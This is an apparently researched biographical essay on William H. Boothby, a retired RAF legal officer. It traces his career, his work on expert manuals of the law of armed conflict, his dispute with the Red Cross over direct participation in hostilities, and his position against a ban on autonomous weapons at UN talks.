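# William H. Boothby: from Royal Air Force lawyer to scholar of weapons law

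## Thirty years as a Royal Air Force lawyer, 1981 to 2011

William H. Boothby, usually called Bill, is a British lawyer and writer on the law of war. He became a legal officer in the Royal Air Force (RAF) in 1981 and retired in July 2011 as Deputy Director of RAF Legal Services, with the one-star rank of Air Commodore. His books cover which weapons international law allows and how armed forces may use them, and the later ones also cover nuclear arms, artificial intelligence (AI) and brain technologies. The Institute for Security and Technology lists him as co-chair of a working group on AI in nuclear command and control (*Air Commodore William Boothby*).

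Much of the argument over AI weapons concerns rules that military lawyers were applying long before the technology arrived. These lawyers advise commanders on what they may attack, and in Britain they also examine new weapons before the forces adopt them. In about 2007, while still serving in the Royal Air Force, Boothby belonged to a group of experts preparing a manual on air and missile warfare. His main task was a paper on the law governing weather aircraft and unmanned aircraft, including armed ones. As Boothby (2025) recalls in *Bill Boothby on his new book “AI Warfare and the Law”*, he realised while writing that researchers were already working on unmanned aircraft that could operate autonomously, so he covered that too. The other experts received his remarks with "a modicum of bemusement". By the time he told the story, diplomats were debating the same topic at the United Nations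 in Geneva.

### The law of armed conflict

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, sets international rules on how states and armed groups may fight and whom they must spare. Some of it is treaty law, which binds the states that join each treaty. The rest is customary law, which binds states because they generally follow a practice and accept it as law. Customary law matters most where states have not joined a treaty. The United States, Israel, Iran and India are not parties to Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949, but customary rules still bind them.

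Weapons law determines which weapons are banned or restricted by states. Targeting law covers whom and what a force may attack, and with what precautions. Its central rule, distinction, requires attackers to tell fighters and military objects from civilians and civilian objects. An ordinary rifle is lawful under weapons law, but a soldier who aims it at a civilian breaks targeting law. Boothby separated the two fields in much this way in Azad's *Legal review of weapons and international law*, an interview for the Bangladeshi newspaper *The Daily Star*. He added a further branch of the law that protects victims, such as prisoners of war, the wounded and the shipwrecked.

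Two customary bans apply to every weapon, whatever treaties a state has signed. The first covers weapons of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering, meaning harm that serves no military purpose. The exploding bullet, which states renounced by treaty in 1868, is an old example, because an ordinary bullet already puts a soldier out of the fight and the explosion only makes the wound worse. The second ban covers weapons that are indiscriminate by nature. A rocket that can't be aimed at anything smaller than a city would fall under it, because even a careful crew could not direct it at a military target.

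In both bans, the words "by nature" or "of a nature to" place the focus on the weapon's design rather than the conduct of the person holding it. How to measure the first ban is contested. In a 2003 article on weapons reviews, McClelland describes one attempt, the SIrUS Project (short for "superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering"). It started from the premise that some of a weapon's effects depend on its design and are therefore foreseeable, and it gave those effects first place in the assessment. This makes the injury easier to study but does not settle how much military benefit would justify it, so a lawyer applying the ban still has to weigh one against the other.

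Besides the two bans, there are treaties on particular technologies, including expanding "dum-dum" bullets, asphyxiating gases, and chemical and biological weapons. Boothby told Azad that states often agreed such rules in response to humanitarian concerns. He also pointed to a passage in a 1907 treaty, repeated in different words in 1977, as the place where ethics and law meet. Under that passage, customary principles and the "dictates of the public conscience" still govern conduct that no specific rule forbids.

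He was blunter about new technology, saying that designers must adjust it to suit the law, not the other way round. States might well agree a new rule on autonomous weapon systems (weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action), but in his view any such rule would add to the existing ones, and the weapons would have to satisfy both.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires each state party to conduct a legal review of new weapons before they reach the battlefield. When a state studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare, it must determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The article prescribes no procedure and creates no international inspector, so each state reviews its own weapons. Boothby told Azad that many states are not known to do so systematically.

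### Postings and rank

Two short notes outline Boothby's service. *Appendix: Contributors*, which accompanied the papers of a conference he attended while still Deputy Director, gives 1981 as the year he started as a legal officer. It lists service in Cyprus, Hong Kong, Germany and Croatia, and a period at the Ministry of Defence in London. The author's note to Boothby's *The Law of Targeting* (2012) lists the same four places abroad but replaces the ministry with "a variety of locations in the United Kingdom".

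Neither note gives dates for his postings, his promotions or his appointment as Deputy Director. Britain returned Hong Kong to China in 1997, so he presumably served there in the first half of his career. Croatia declared independence in 1991, and British forces had little reason to be there before the wars that followed, so that posting was in the 1990s or later. His work in these places is undocumented, but an RAF lawyer abroad might have prosecuted airmen, helped families with private legal problems or advised a headquarters.

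In his last post, Boothby was deputy to the RAF's Director of Legal Services. Today's director is the senior lawyer advising the Air Force Board and the Chief of the Air Staff, the professional head of the RAF, according to the Royal Air Force's *Air Vice-Marshal Mark Phelps*. If the director's job was similar in his day, Boothby spent his final years in the RAF close to the top of the service, in a post that involved at least as much management and policy as battlefield advice.

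Most later biographies add nothing on these points because they are copies of one another. Four of them open with practically the same sentence about his retirement in July 2011: *Dr William Boothby* from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), the Institute for Security and Technology's page, Lawfire's *Dr. William Boothby, Air Cdre, RAF (ret.)* and a training site's facilitator profile, *Bill Boothby*. The Lawfire and Institute versions also both date his book on AI to January 2024, though it came out in January 2025. Boothby probably supplied the text himself. Because the four pages repeat one paragraph, they count as a single source, but there is no reason to doubt the retirement date, which fits the 2012 author's note calling him recently retired.

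### A legal branch that moved towards operations

His profession is better documented than his own career. Westbury (2026), in *1923-2023*, traces a century of RAF lawyers, starting with the Air Ministry order that created the branch in June 1923. The early legal officers handled discipline, advising on police reports and prosecuting at courts-martial. They also assisted inquiries and helped airmen with personal legal matters. They did not advise on how to fight, even in the Second World War. That war strained the lawyers because the RAF grew past a million people and its courts-martial rose from 219 in the year to August 1939 to 3,800 in the year to August 1945.

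In 1948 the RAF's lawyers separated from the Judge Advocate General's office so that the same department no longer both prosecuted and supervised courts-martial. Their new directorate still did mainly disciplinary work, much of it among the large RAF garrison in West Germany.

Westbury dates the first real change to 1972, when RAF lawyers met in Whitehall to discuss the shortcomings of the existing system. Until then, the only training in the law of armed conflict had been one short lecture to new officers by staff who were not lawyers. The RAF replaced it with a programme for officers and other ranks that continued after initial training, and created a senior post to oversee it. Lawyers from the three services also began drafting a joint manual on the subject. It took them until 2004, and Boothby later sat on its editorial board.

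Additional Protocol I, which followed, requires states to review weapons and to make legal advisers available to military commanders when necessary. By the time Boothby joined in 1981, RAF lawyers were regularly teaching the law to personnel about to deploy, helping to draft policy and taking part in joint exercises, but none had yet deployed to advise on combat. Army lawyers did so first, in the Falklands War of 1982. The RAF followed in the Gulf War of 1990–91, sending two legal officers to the British headquarters in Riyadh.

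The Gulf War changed the branch because aircraft played the leading part in it. RAF lawyers now advised commanders directly on targets, the handling of prisoners and rules of engagement, which are a government's orders to its forces about when they may use force. These rules are often stricter than the law. A lawful strike may still be expected to cause more civilian casualties than the government will accept, and Westbury describes this as the difference between what a commander *could* attack and what he *should*. After the war the branch gave more weight to operational training. It gained a post at the new joint headquarters in 1996, and its officers served in Bosnia and Iraq, in allied air operations centres and on detachment to the United Nations. From about 2000, advice on targeting law was a specific part of the job, in the field and at the strategic level.

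Commanders came to value this. A British brigadier, Ginn, said in 2020 that he would not go on any operation without a lawyer at his side. Westbury also quotes the writer Michael Ignatieff, who was less comfortable with the practice and said that lawyers give hard-pressed commanders legal cover by turning complex moral issues into technical ones. She cautions that legal advice does not lift a commander's personal responsibility. Westbury is a serving RAF lawyer who was drawn to the job by its operational side, and she relies heavily on an internal history by a former Director, so hers is the branch's own account of its rise.

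Boothby served through this change. When he joined, discipline was still a large part of the work, and by the time he left, no British air campaign ran without legal advice on its targets. That experience probably influenced his later books in a general way, but the particulars are missing. Westbury does not mention him, and of the two lawyers who went to Riyadh, she names only Richard Charles, later the Director. No biographical note places Boothby in the Gulf or in an air operations centre.

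### Did he review weapons?

Although weapons law became Boothby's specialism, the published notes on his career contain no mention of him carrying out or supervising a legal weapons review. This is only weak evidence that he never did, given how Britain handles such reviews.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Weapon Reviews* (2016) is a rare public description of that procedure. Three military lawyers, one each from the navy, army and air force, carry out the reviews at the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre, a defence think tank at Shrivenham in the west of England. They normally serve there for three years. A lead reviewer follows each new technology through at least three points: the decision to fund its development, the decision to buy it, and its entry into service. The reviewer asks for test results, including live firings and computer modelling, then sends a draft to the procurement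 team to check that the lawyer has understood the engineering. A second lawyer also signs the final advice. When a war creates an urgent need, the reviewer can give the first advice orally and provide the full version later.

The reviews cover more than weapons in the ordinary sense. Laser designators, data links and software that processes target data all need a review, so a program for picking out targets would need one even if it fired nothing. A new use for old equipment may also need one. If Britain buys a weapon that an ally has already reviewed, it still does its own review, because the two countries may have joined different treaties or may read the same treaty differently. When the lawyers conclude that an item such as a tactical radio falls outside Article 36, they record that decision too.

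An RAF lawyer could therefore have spent three years on reviews and then moved on, and "a variety of locations in the United Kingdom" could include a posting to Shrivenham. But the centre is outside the individual services' chains of command, so a Deputy Director of RAF Legal Services would not have supervised its reviews as part of that job. Both inferences assume that the arrangements of 2016 already existed while he served, and the ministry's description does not establish that they did. Britain ratified Additional Protocol I only in 1998, so the Article 36 duty bound it for at most the last thirteen years of his service.

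Secrecy explains much of the gap. Reviews deal with classified details of how weapons perform, and the UK Ministry of Defence conceded in 2016 that states had published little about how they carry out reviews. Britain's moves towards openness came after Boothby had left. In autumn 2015 it held the first international forum on weapons reviews, with fourteen states taking part, according to the UK government's *Voluntary Report on the Implementation of International Humanitarian Law at Domestic Level*. The government published that report, its first voluntary one on applying the law of armed conflict, in March 2019.

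After retiring, he had contact with people who conduct weapons reviews. In 2016 he spoke on the regulation of weapons at a meeting in Sanremo, just before a panel on review procedures, according to the contents list of the proceedings, *Weapons and international rule of law* (International Institute of Humanitarian Law, 2017). He told Azad that he was committed to teaching the law to people engaged in reviews around the world, but did not say whether he had ever conducted one himself.

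## Work on expert manuals and with the Red Cross

Boothby also helped to write at least five of the texts that military lawyers consult on parts of the law of armed conflict. Only one was official, the UK's *Manual of the Law of Armed Conflict* (2004), whose editorial board he later joined. Independent groups of specialists produced the other four, which dealt with air warfare, cyber warfare, peace operations and when a civilian becomes a lawful target.

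Official and independent manuals differ in authority. A defence ministry's manual tells its own forces what the law requires, and lawyers elsewhere can cite it as evidence of what that state accepts. They have to be careful when using it to prove customary law, because a state that has joined Additional Protocol I will put the protocol's rules in its manual. Boothby (2010), in *And for Such Time As*, therefore looked mainly to states outside the treaty for evidence of custom. By that reasoning, the British manual is good evidence of how Britain reads the protocol but weak evidence of what binds the United States.

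Contributors to an expert manual take part in a personal capacity, not as representatives of states. The manual's rules bind a state only where they correctly describe treaty or customary law that already binds that state.

The introduction to the *Tallinn Manual on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Warfare*, published in 2013, describes how its group of experts worked. The NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence, a military organisation in Estonia, invited them in 2009. Each expert researched a topic and proposed rules on it. Three teams revised the combined draft, and the whole group debated it in eight three-day meetings between 2010 and 2012. An editorial committee met twelve more times to work on the commentary, and outside specialists reviewed the result. The experts approved the final text in July 2012.

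Every expert had to agree to a rule before the group adopted it. Some wanted stricter or looser wording, and the commentary under each rule explains the competing views without naming who held them. This procedure favours rules broad enough for everyone to accept, which can leave the hardest questions to the commentary. Three organisations, including the Red Cross, sent observers who could join the discussion but could not block a rule.

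### The Red Cross meetings on civilians who fight

Additional Protocol I protects civilians from attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". The treaty does not define "a direct part" or specify how long "such time" lasts. Both omissions troubled coalition forces in Iraq and Afghanistan, where many of those shooting at them wore no uniform.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, held five expert meetings on direct participation in hostilities between 2003 and 2008. Nils Melzer, the ICRC lawyer in charge, wrote the report on the last one, *Fifth Expert Meeting on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (2008). According to Melzer, about forty specialists took part, from armed forces, governments, universities and other organisations. The aim was to interpret the existing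 law, not to develop it. Boothby belonged to the group, but Melzer usually attributes arguments to "some experts" or "one expert", so it is impossible to tell what Boothby said.

The ICRC's Assembly adopted the outcome on 26 February 2009. Its author was again Melzer (2009), in *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities*. Under the guidance, an act counts as direct participation only if it passes three tests, which Schmitt (2010) lists as threshold of harm, direct causation and belligerent nexus:

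- **Threshold of harm:** the act must be likely to damage one side's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy people or things that the law protects.
- **Direct causation:** the act, or a coordinated operation of which it is an integral part, must bring about that harm directly.
- **Belligerent nexus:** the act must be designed to help one side in the conflict at the expense of another.

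A villager who fires on a convoy passes all three tests. A worker in a distant munitions factory normally fails the second, and a bandit who robs the convoy for money fails the third.

Under the guidance, someone with a continuous combat function in an organised armed group stops being a civilian, and the enemy may attack him at any time until he gives up that role. A civilian without such a role loses protection only during each hostile act, including preparations for it and the journey there and back. Protection then returns until the next act, a pattern lawyers call the "revolving door". Several experts at the 2008 meeting disliked the phrase because it made civilians sound like cheats.

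### Boothby's objection

In 2010 the *New York University Journal of International Law and Politics* published a forum on the guidance. Boothby, still a serving RAF officer but writing in a personal capacity, addressed how long civilians who take part in hostilities lose their protection from attack. He accepted that a civilian who commits a single hostile act regains protection afterwards, but argued that one who does so repeatedly should remain unprotected between acts, whether or not he belongs to an armed group.

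Part of his case was that the guidance treated the two sides unfairly. The enemy may attack a soldier, even a cook, at any time during the war, but the guidance protects a man who ambushes soldiers every week from attack between ambushes if he belongs to no group. Boothby thought troops would lose respect for a law that treated them this way, and that uninvolved civilians would eventually suffer for it. Other military lawyers shared this prediction, but he cited their opinions more than evidence that it had happened.

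He also argued from the treaty's wording. To "participate", in its ordinary sense, can mean doing one thing or being involved in a series of things over a period. In the second sense, "for such time" can cover the whole series. The ICRC's own 1987 commentary on the protocols describes a civilian as unprotected for as long as his participation lasts, which Boothby read as one continuous period.

His other complaints were about when each act begins and ends. The guidance treats a fighter's return as over once he has separated from the operation, for example by hiding his weapon. Boothby replied that a regular fighter who cleans and hides his weapon is preparing for the next attack. He also thought the guidance wrong to count only preparations for a specific hostile act, but he found it hard to define a wider category. His own example comes close to the distinction he was criticising, because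 it treats a person who assembles a bomb for a particular mission as taking a direct part, but one who assembles bombs for unspecified future attacks as merely building up capacity.

The argument from customary law is the weakest part of the article. Boothby relied heavily on the position of the United States, which rejected the revolving door, but his source for that position was private correspondence with W. Hays Parks, an American military lawyer. He also cited the government of Israel, which had told its Supreme Court that custom set no time limit. As Boothby acknowledged, the court rejected that view and held that the whole treaty clause, including "for such time", was customary. He called his reading of custom "at least arguable" in the body of the article but presented it as correct in the conclusion.

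### The farmer who plants bombs

Melzer defended the guidance in the same volume of the journal. His report on the 2008 meeting had already set out both sides of the argument about timing. Those who wanted continuous loss of protection gave the example of farmers who live peacefully for months until one of the warring parties forces them to lay mines on six nights in a row. The farmers then go back to their fields and never join an armed group.

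Suppose one such farmer plants a roadside bomb each night and works his land by day. The two views give different answers about when enemy soldiers may attack him:

| Moment | Red Cross guidance | Boothby |
|---|---|---|
| First night, on his way to the road or planting the bomb | Yes | Yes |
| Next morning in his field, with no sign that he will do it again | No | No |
| Fifth day in his field, after four nights of planting bombs | No | Yes |
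| Fifth night, setting out again | Yes | Yes |
| Months later, after he has clearly stopped | No | No |

The disagreement is therefore mostly about the days between acts. Boothby did not say how many acts make participation persistent rather than sporadic. Some experts at the 2008 meeting thought soldiers might give a civilian the benefit of the doubt after a second act, but hardly after a third.

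Boothby proposed that a civilian who stops taking part should regain his immunity after either a clear act of disengagement or a long enough period without hostile acts. If the farmer has stopped but the enemy, after taking reasonable precautions, doesn't know it, the farmer bears the risk of being attacked. Such an attack would be wrongful but not a crime, because the attacker made an honest mistake of fact. Boothby argued that the civilian should bear this risk because he chose to take part, and cited the UK manual, under which a civilian who takes a direct part loses his immunity. This reasoning fits a volunteer much better than a farmer acting under threat, yet Boothby applied the same rule to people who participate "voluntarily or otherwise".

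The experts who opposed continuous loss of protection thought the treaty was already clear, because its drafters had chosen "for such time" to rule out the claim "once a direct participant, always a direct participant". They also doubted that soldiers could apply the alternative. A patrol that sees a man in a field usually does not know how many bombs he has planted, so it would have to rely on informants and intelligence reports, which are often wrong. Even a reliable report of what he did last week would not prove what he plans for tonight. Boothby answered that commanders never have certainty and must make inferences in good faith from whatever information they can reasonably get, but in this situation a mistaken inference would kill a man who is only farming.

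The dispute matters more in practice if many persistent fighters belong to no group. The meeting's organisers thought that repeated attacks were typical of organised fighters, whom the guidance already allows soldiers to attack at any time. Some of their critics said that soldiers would treat repeated attacks as strong evidence of membership anyway. If so, both rules would often lead to the same decision, and the farmer under threat would be one of the few people whose lives depended on which rule applied.

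Boothby ended by welcoming the guidance as an important event and predicting that states' practice on the battlefield would decide the matter. The United States still rejects revolving-door protection in its Department of Defense Law of War Manual, first issued in 2015. *Totality of the Circumstances* (2017) contrasts the manual's approach with the ICRC's.

### Air warfare and unmanned aircraft

While the Red Cross meetings continued, Boothby also worked on a manual of air warfare. States had never agreed a comprehensive treaty on the subject, so much of the law was customary and scattered. In 2004, Harvard University's Program on Humanitarian Policy and Conflict Research (HPCR) brought together a group led by the Israeli scholar Yoram Dinstein. Switzerland provided most of the money. The group adopted the *Manual on International Law Applicable to Air and Missile Warfare* by consensus in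 Bern on 15 May 2009. The manual has 175 rules, and a smaller team wrote a separate commentary.

Each member studied a particular area, and Boothby's included unmanned aircraft. The remarks on autonomous operation in his paper may have bemused his colleagues, but he later traced his 2025 book on AI to that paper.

The finished manual treats unmanned aircraft like any other aircraft. The experts defined two kinds of unmanned aircraft. An "unmanned aerial vehicle" carries no weapon and cannot control one. An "unmanned combat aerial vehicle" is a military aircraft that carries and launches a weapon, or that can use on-board technology to direct one to a target. Neither definition mentions autonomy, and the second would fit both a remotely piloted drone and one that picked its own targets.

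The manual defines a military aircraft as one that belongs to a state's armed forces, carries military markings, has a military commander and is "controlled, manned or preprogrammed" by a crew under military discipline. An aircraft that flies a mission with nobody at the controls can still qualify if a military crew programmed it beforehand. This matters because only military aircraft may carry out attacks. Boothby's paper may have influenced that wording, though the manual does not attribute its rules to individual members.

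He returned to the subject with Melzer, his opponent in the argument over timing, in *Law of Air and Missile Warfare*, a course for military instructors that they wrote on behalf of the Swiss defence department. The course is undated, but they describe it as a follow-up to seminars on the Harvard manual, which they date to 2010, so they wrote it after the manual appeared. It assumes no legal training and offers lectures with speaking notes, slides and exercises, ideally spread over four days.

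The first five modules teach the content of the Harvard manual. Module 6 adds about eleven pages on the legal challenges of new technologies and fills the third afternoon of the course. In their overview, Melzer and Boothby name these technologies as drones and automatic and autonomous systems.

### Cyber warfare and peace operations

Boothby next worked on the *Tallinn Manual on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Warfare*. Twenty scholars and practitioners wrote its ninety-five rules under Michael Schmitt, the American scholar who had criticised the Red Cross guidance. The group often consulted the British, American, Canadian and German military manuals, and it included people who had helped to draft each of them. Boothby was probably one of those who had worked on the British manual. He retired from the RAF partway through the drafting of the *Tallinn Manual*.

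Accounts of Boothby's role in the Tallinn Manual differ. van Coller (2025), in *'AI Warfare and the Law' by Bill Boothby*, places him on the drafting committee of Tallinn 2.0, the expanded 2017 edition, and attributes the project to the Council of Europe. The biographical note to Boothby's own article mentions only the 2013 manual, which lists him on its editorial committee. Van Coller probably had the role roughly right but the edition wrong. He is mistaken about the Council of Europe, since the NATO centre in Tallinn sponsored both editions.

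The same note lists the *Leuven Manual on the International Law Applicable to Peace Operations* (2017). Boothby belonged to its group of experts and edited it with Terry Gill, Dieter Fleck and Alfons Vanheusden. The manual deals with forces that the United Nations or a regional organisation sends to keep or restore peace, often where it is unclear whether the law of armed conflict applies.

### Restating the law or making it

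Critics of these projects object that a few dozen unelected specialists can end up making law for states that never agreed to it. The objection came up during the Red Cross process. One part of the draft guidance limited the force that soldiers could use even against a lawful target, so they might have to capture him if they could do so safely. Some experts reported that their governments were alarmed and warned that states would ignore the document if the passage stayed in. Others thought it improper to yield to governments, because everyone was there in a personal capacity and the ICRC and the experts answered to "humanity as a whole".

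The passage stayed in. *The Washington Times* reported in June 2009 that a dozen experts had withdrawn their support, and *ICRC Guidance on Direct Participation in Hostilities* (2010) describes the process as contentious and without consensus. In the *Harvard National Security Journal*, Schmitt argued that the guidance repeatedly favoured humanity over military necessity, which would probably make states sceptical of it.

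The usual reply is that the experts only restate existing law. National Security Law Brief's *ICRC Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* notes that the ICRC says its guidance does not try to change binding rules. The Harvard experts wrote a similar aim into their second rule. This reply is convincing where a manual repeats a treaty that nearly every state has joined, but less convincing for cyber warfare, on which there was no treaty and little public state practice. The introduction to the NATO CCD COE manual concedes that not every assertion in it is an incontrovertible restatement of the law. Its experts also used the Harvard manual and an ICRC study as evidence of custom, and relied in the end on their own professional judgement. Boothby, Melzer and Schmitt each sat on several expert groups, so one manual's support for another is not fully independent.

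Rule 9 of the Harvard manual, which covers Boothby's own specialism, requires all states, not only the parties to Additional Protocol I, to assess the legality of weapons before fielding them. The rule is narrower than the Protocol's Article 36, but it still needs a general practice behind it to count as customary law. Boothby's remark to Azad that many states have no known system of review casts doubt on whether that practice exists, though some of those states may review weapons in secret. If they don't, Rule 9 looks more like a duty the experts thought states ought to have than a restatement of existing law.

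## The doctorate and the books on weapons and targeting, 2009 to 2018

In 2009, while still serving in the RAF, Boothby received a doctorate in international law (Doktor der Rechte) from the Europa-Universität Viadrina in Frankfurt (Oder), Germany. Oxford University Press published his thesis the same year as *Weapons and the Law of Armed Conflict*.

He knew the subject from practice, although the short notes on his career leave out weapons reviews. In *William H. Boothby, Weapons Law and The Law of Armed Conflict*, a review of the book's second edition, the Polish scholar Kowalczewska (2016) writes that he led the team of lawyers from all three services that designed and introduced Britain's system of legal weapons reviews. The team worked at the Joint Doctrine and Concepts Centre, which became the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre at Shrivenham in 2006. The procedure that the ministry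 described in 2016 probably grew out of that system.

### Unlawful weapons and unlawful uses

Few books at the time covered weapons law as a whole. The reviewer in Lawfare's *"Weapons and the Law of Armed Conflict," by William Boothby* (2015) writes that he had relied on Red Cross reports, American defence documents, journal articles and single chapters in general works.

Boothby begins with the history of weapons treaties, the sources of the law, and how weapons law relates to targeting law. Two chapters then deal with the customary bans on superfluous injury and on indiscriminate weapons, and a third with damage to the environment. Most of the rest covers weapons by type, including poison, bullets, mines, lasers and weapons at sea. Legal review and new technology come near the end. Boothby warns that arguing by analogy offers no "shortcut", since a treaty on one weapon doesn't extend to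 another just because the two are alike. A reviewer has to look up the rules for each weapon, which is why the book covers so many.

Boothby used a weapon's "designed purpose" to separate unlawful weapons from unlawful uses of lawful ones. A weapons reviewer asks what injury the weapon normally causes when soldiers use it for the purpose its makers intended, and disregards the effects of possible misuse.

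In its 2005 study of customary law, the ICRC framed the ban on exploding bullets in terms of "foreseeable use". Boothby preferred to ask about the "usual or normal effect" of a weapon used as designed. Anyone can foresee that some gunner will fire a heavy machine-gun round meant to explode inside a vehicle's engine at a person instead, causing an appalling wound. The round itself might therefore be unlawful under the ICRC's wording. Under Boothby's wording it is lawful, though a gunner who aims it at a person may still break the law.

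This test stops a reviewer from condemning a useful weapon because of one bad attack. It also relies heavily on the manufacturer's account of what the weapon is for. If troops routinely fire anti-vehicle rounds at people, a review of the design alone will miss most of the harm.

Boothby treated indiscriminate weapons similarly. The law bans some outright and others only in the surroundings where they are indiscriminate. This distinction became important for autonomous weapon systems, because a machine that can't recognise civilians might still be lawful in the open ocean, where there may be none.

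Lawfare's reviewer kept the book close at hand. He liked Boothby's grasp of air operations and praised him for distinguishing settled doctrine from his own interpretations. He was a sympathetic reader, though, and thought some campaign groups' interpretations of the law "woefully ignorant".

### The second edition

By the time the second edition appeared in 2016, states had made it a war crime to use expanding bullets in civil wars and had adopted an Arms Trade Treaty. The library description of *Weapons and the Law of Armed Conflict (2nd Edition)* mentions new treaty law on both subjects and new material on weapons in outer space. Kowalczewska considered the additions on technology the most important. Boothby now covered cyber weapons, remotely controlled and autonomous weapon systems, microwave devices for defeating roadside bombs, nanotechnology, and metamaterials, which are engineered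 to have properties that natural materials lack.

Kowalczewska called the book the "Bible" of weapons law, but regretted that a lawyer with his experience did not say which new rules he wanted. He also took no clear position on how much morality should count in judging a weapon, although diplomats discussing autonomous weapons raised it constantly. He left both matters to states.

Boothby did not always refrain from giving opinions about what the law ought to be. He argued that the most ambitious treaties are not always the best, because they can end with states disregarding the law. This is such an opinion, though it can be put as an observation about how treaties fare.

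### Targets and campaigners

*The Law of Targeting*, which Oxford published in August 2012, covers the questions a commander must answer when using a weapon, which a lawyer may have approved years earlier. Besides distinction, the commander has to apply the rules on proportionality and precautions. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The rule on precautions requires attackers to check the target, choose methods that spare civilians where feasible, and call off the attack if the facts change.

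In 652 pages, Boothby examined how these rules apply to naval, air, space and cyber warfare. He gave separate chapters to direct participation in hostilities, the care required in a bombing campaign, and the consequences of attacks that go wrong. According to the publisher's description, targeting is the main way of achieving strategic goals in war, and forces that break the rules put those goals at risk. A commander can accept this argument for obeying the law without any humanitarian feeling. Emily Crawford, in the *British Yearbook of International Law*, praised the book for combining scholarship with an understanding of operations. The publisher selected her remarks for publicity and may have left out any criticisms she made.

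In *Conflict Law*, his next book, Boothby (2014) examined whether new technology, new kinds of fighter and human rights law were undermining the established rules. He took the pressures one at a time, among them automated and autonomous attack, detention and modern media. For each, he set out the existing law and tried to identify the exact problem. For example, the rules on deception let an army fool its enemy with decoys but not by posing as a hospital, and Boothby considered what such rules mean for certain cyber operations. He concluded that, in general, the established rules still applied and states should concentrate on complying with them.

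In *Conflict Law*, Boothby also returned to a complaint from the end of his first book, that international campaign groups had gained an outsize influence over weapons law, beginning with the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. By 2014 some of the same groups wanted a ban on autonomous weapons. Kowalczewska noticed that in the 2016 edition he was again cool towards the campaigners and explained why military powers behave as they do.

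### The American manual

Boothby had planned to write next about technologies with both military and civilian uses. He recalls in *New Technologies and the Law in War and Peace* that he was instead invited to write a chapter criticising part of the US Department of Defense Law of War Manual. He then spent most of a year examining the whole manual with Wolff Heintschel von Heinegg, who held a chair of public law at Viadrina and had served with him on the air and cyber manuals.

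*The Law of War* (Boothby and Heintschel von Heinegg, 2018) examined whether the Pentagon's manual on the subject stated the law accurately and completely. It went through the text paragraph by paragraph and included a chapter on the changes the department made after first publishing the manual in 2015. Boothby was not a hostile reader, having relied in 2010 on the American rejection of revolving-door protection to support his own argument against the Red Cross.

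### Speaking against a ban at the United Nations

Boothby was working on autonomous weapons before these later books. In September 2011, two months after he retired, specialists met in Sanremo to discuss new weapons. The proceedings, the International Institute of Humanitarian Law's *34th Round Table*, include his paper on autonomous systems and precautions in attack.

On 15 April 2015 Boothby spoke at a week of talks in Geneva attended by representatives of ninety countries. The talks were held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that lets states add bans or restrictions on particular weapons. His session was on whether greater autonomy in weapons challenges the law of armed conflict. According to Wareham (2015), in *Report on Activities*, he and the American law professor Eric Talbot Jensen both argued that existing law was sufficient. They rejected a ban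 or a moratorium and recommended that states concentrate on legal weapons reviews. Wareham coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which opposed their position, but her summary is brief and neutral.

A blogger for The New Atlantis, an American magazine, gave a less neutral account. He attended with a group of scientists campaigning for a ban. Many delegations wanted states to require "meaningful human control" over weapons. Boothby replied that such control was incompatible with an autonomous weapon system. "That may be obvious," he said, "but I do believe it is worth stating." The blogger agreed entirely and wanted a ban for that reason.

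Boothby based his position on the principle he gave Azad, that designers must fit technology to the law and that any new treaty adds to the existing rules. The rule of distinction already forbids an army to use a machine among farmers if it can't tell them from soldiers. A ban would also outlaw any future machine that could make that distinction and obey the law. The Greek delegation saw this difficulty and asked what legal basis a ban would have if the weapons complied fully. It could suggest only the Martens Clause, the treaty passage on public conscience that Boothby cited to Azad, and it doubted that this was enough.

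The year before, Bonnie Docherty had said in the campaigning organisation Human Rights Watch's *Statement on International Humanitarian Law, CCW meeting on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2014) that the weapons' inability to comply with existing law was a major problem and that a new legal instrument was the best solution. Steve Goose spoke for the organisation in Boothby's session. In its 2015 statement of the same title, he argued that distinction and proportionality demand human judgement, which machines were unlikely ever to attain. He also thought it "inconceivable" that armies would keep such weapons to a few carefully limited roles once they had them.

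Goose then noted that when campaigners first called for a ban on cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over an area, military lawyers, "including notably Bill Boothby", had said that it was unnecessary and unachievable. States adopted one in 2008, so Boothby was wrong to think a ban unachievable. Whether it was necessary is harder to judge, because the United States, Russia and China, which hold much of the world's stock, never joined. Goose was also wrong to expect a comprehensive ban on autonomous weapons within a few years. By late 2026 there was still none.

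Weapons reviews were the weaker part of Boothby's case. Kathleen Lawand, the Red Cross lawyer on the panel, encouraged every state to conduct them but thought there were too many issues to leave to national reviews alone, since countries might apply the law inconsistently. India's delegation asked at what point a gradually improving weapon becomes new enough to need a review. China's delegation asked why, if Article 36 was enough, states had later adopted the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

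Boothby could reply to China that he had never objected to additional treaties in principle. It is harder for him to answer the concern that states don't carry out weapons reviews, because these were his main safeguard and he acknowledged that much of the world may be neglecting its duty to do them. He pressed governments to begin reviews and wanted them to discuss the problems of new technology with one another, under the 1980 convention or elsewhere at the United Nations.

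### A person on the loop

Boothby gave his fullest answer on autonomous weapons in *New Technologies and the Law in War and Peace*, which he edited and finished in April 2018. In the introduction he recalls drafting legal advice in longhand as a young RAF lawyer and later dictating it to secretaries, who were eventually replaced by computers. The book examines whether lawyers dealing with a technology in war can learn from how peacetime law handles it, and vice versa. Boothby doubted that any general formula would emerge and said that rules must suit the particular technology and its use.

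Boothby wrote seven of the book's fifteen chapters. Three explain the book's purpose, weapons law and the law on conducting hostilities. The other four cover cyber capabilities, autonomy, biometrics (identifying people by their physical features) and his conclusions. Ten other specialists wrote on subjects such as human enhancement, outer space and brain technologies.

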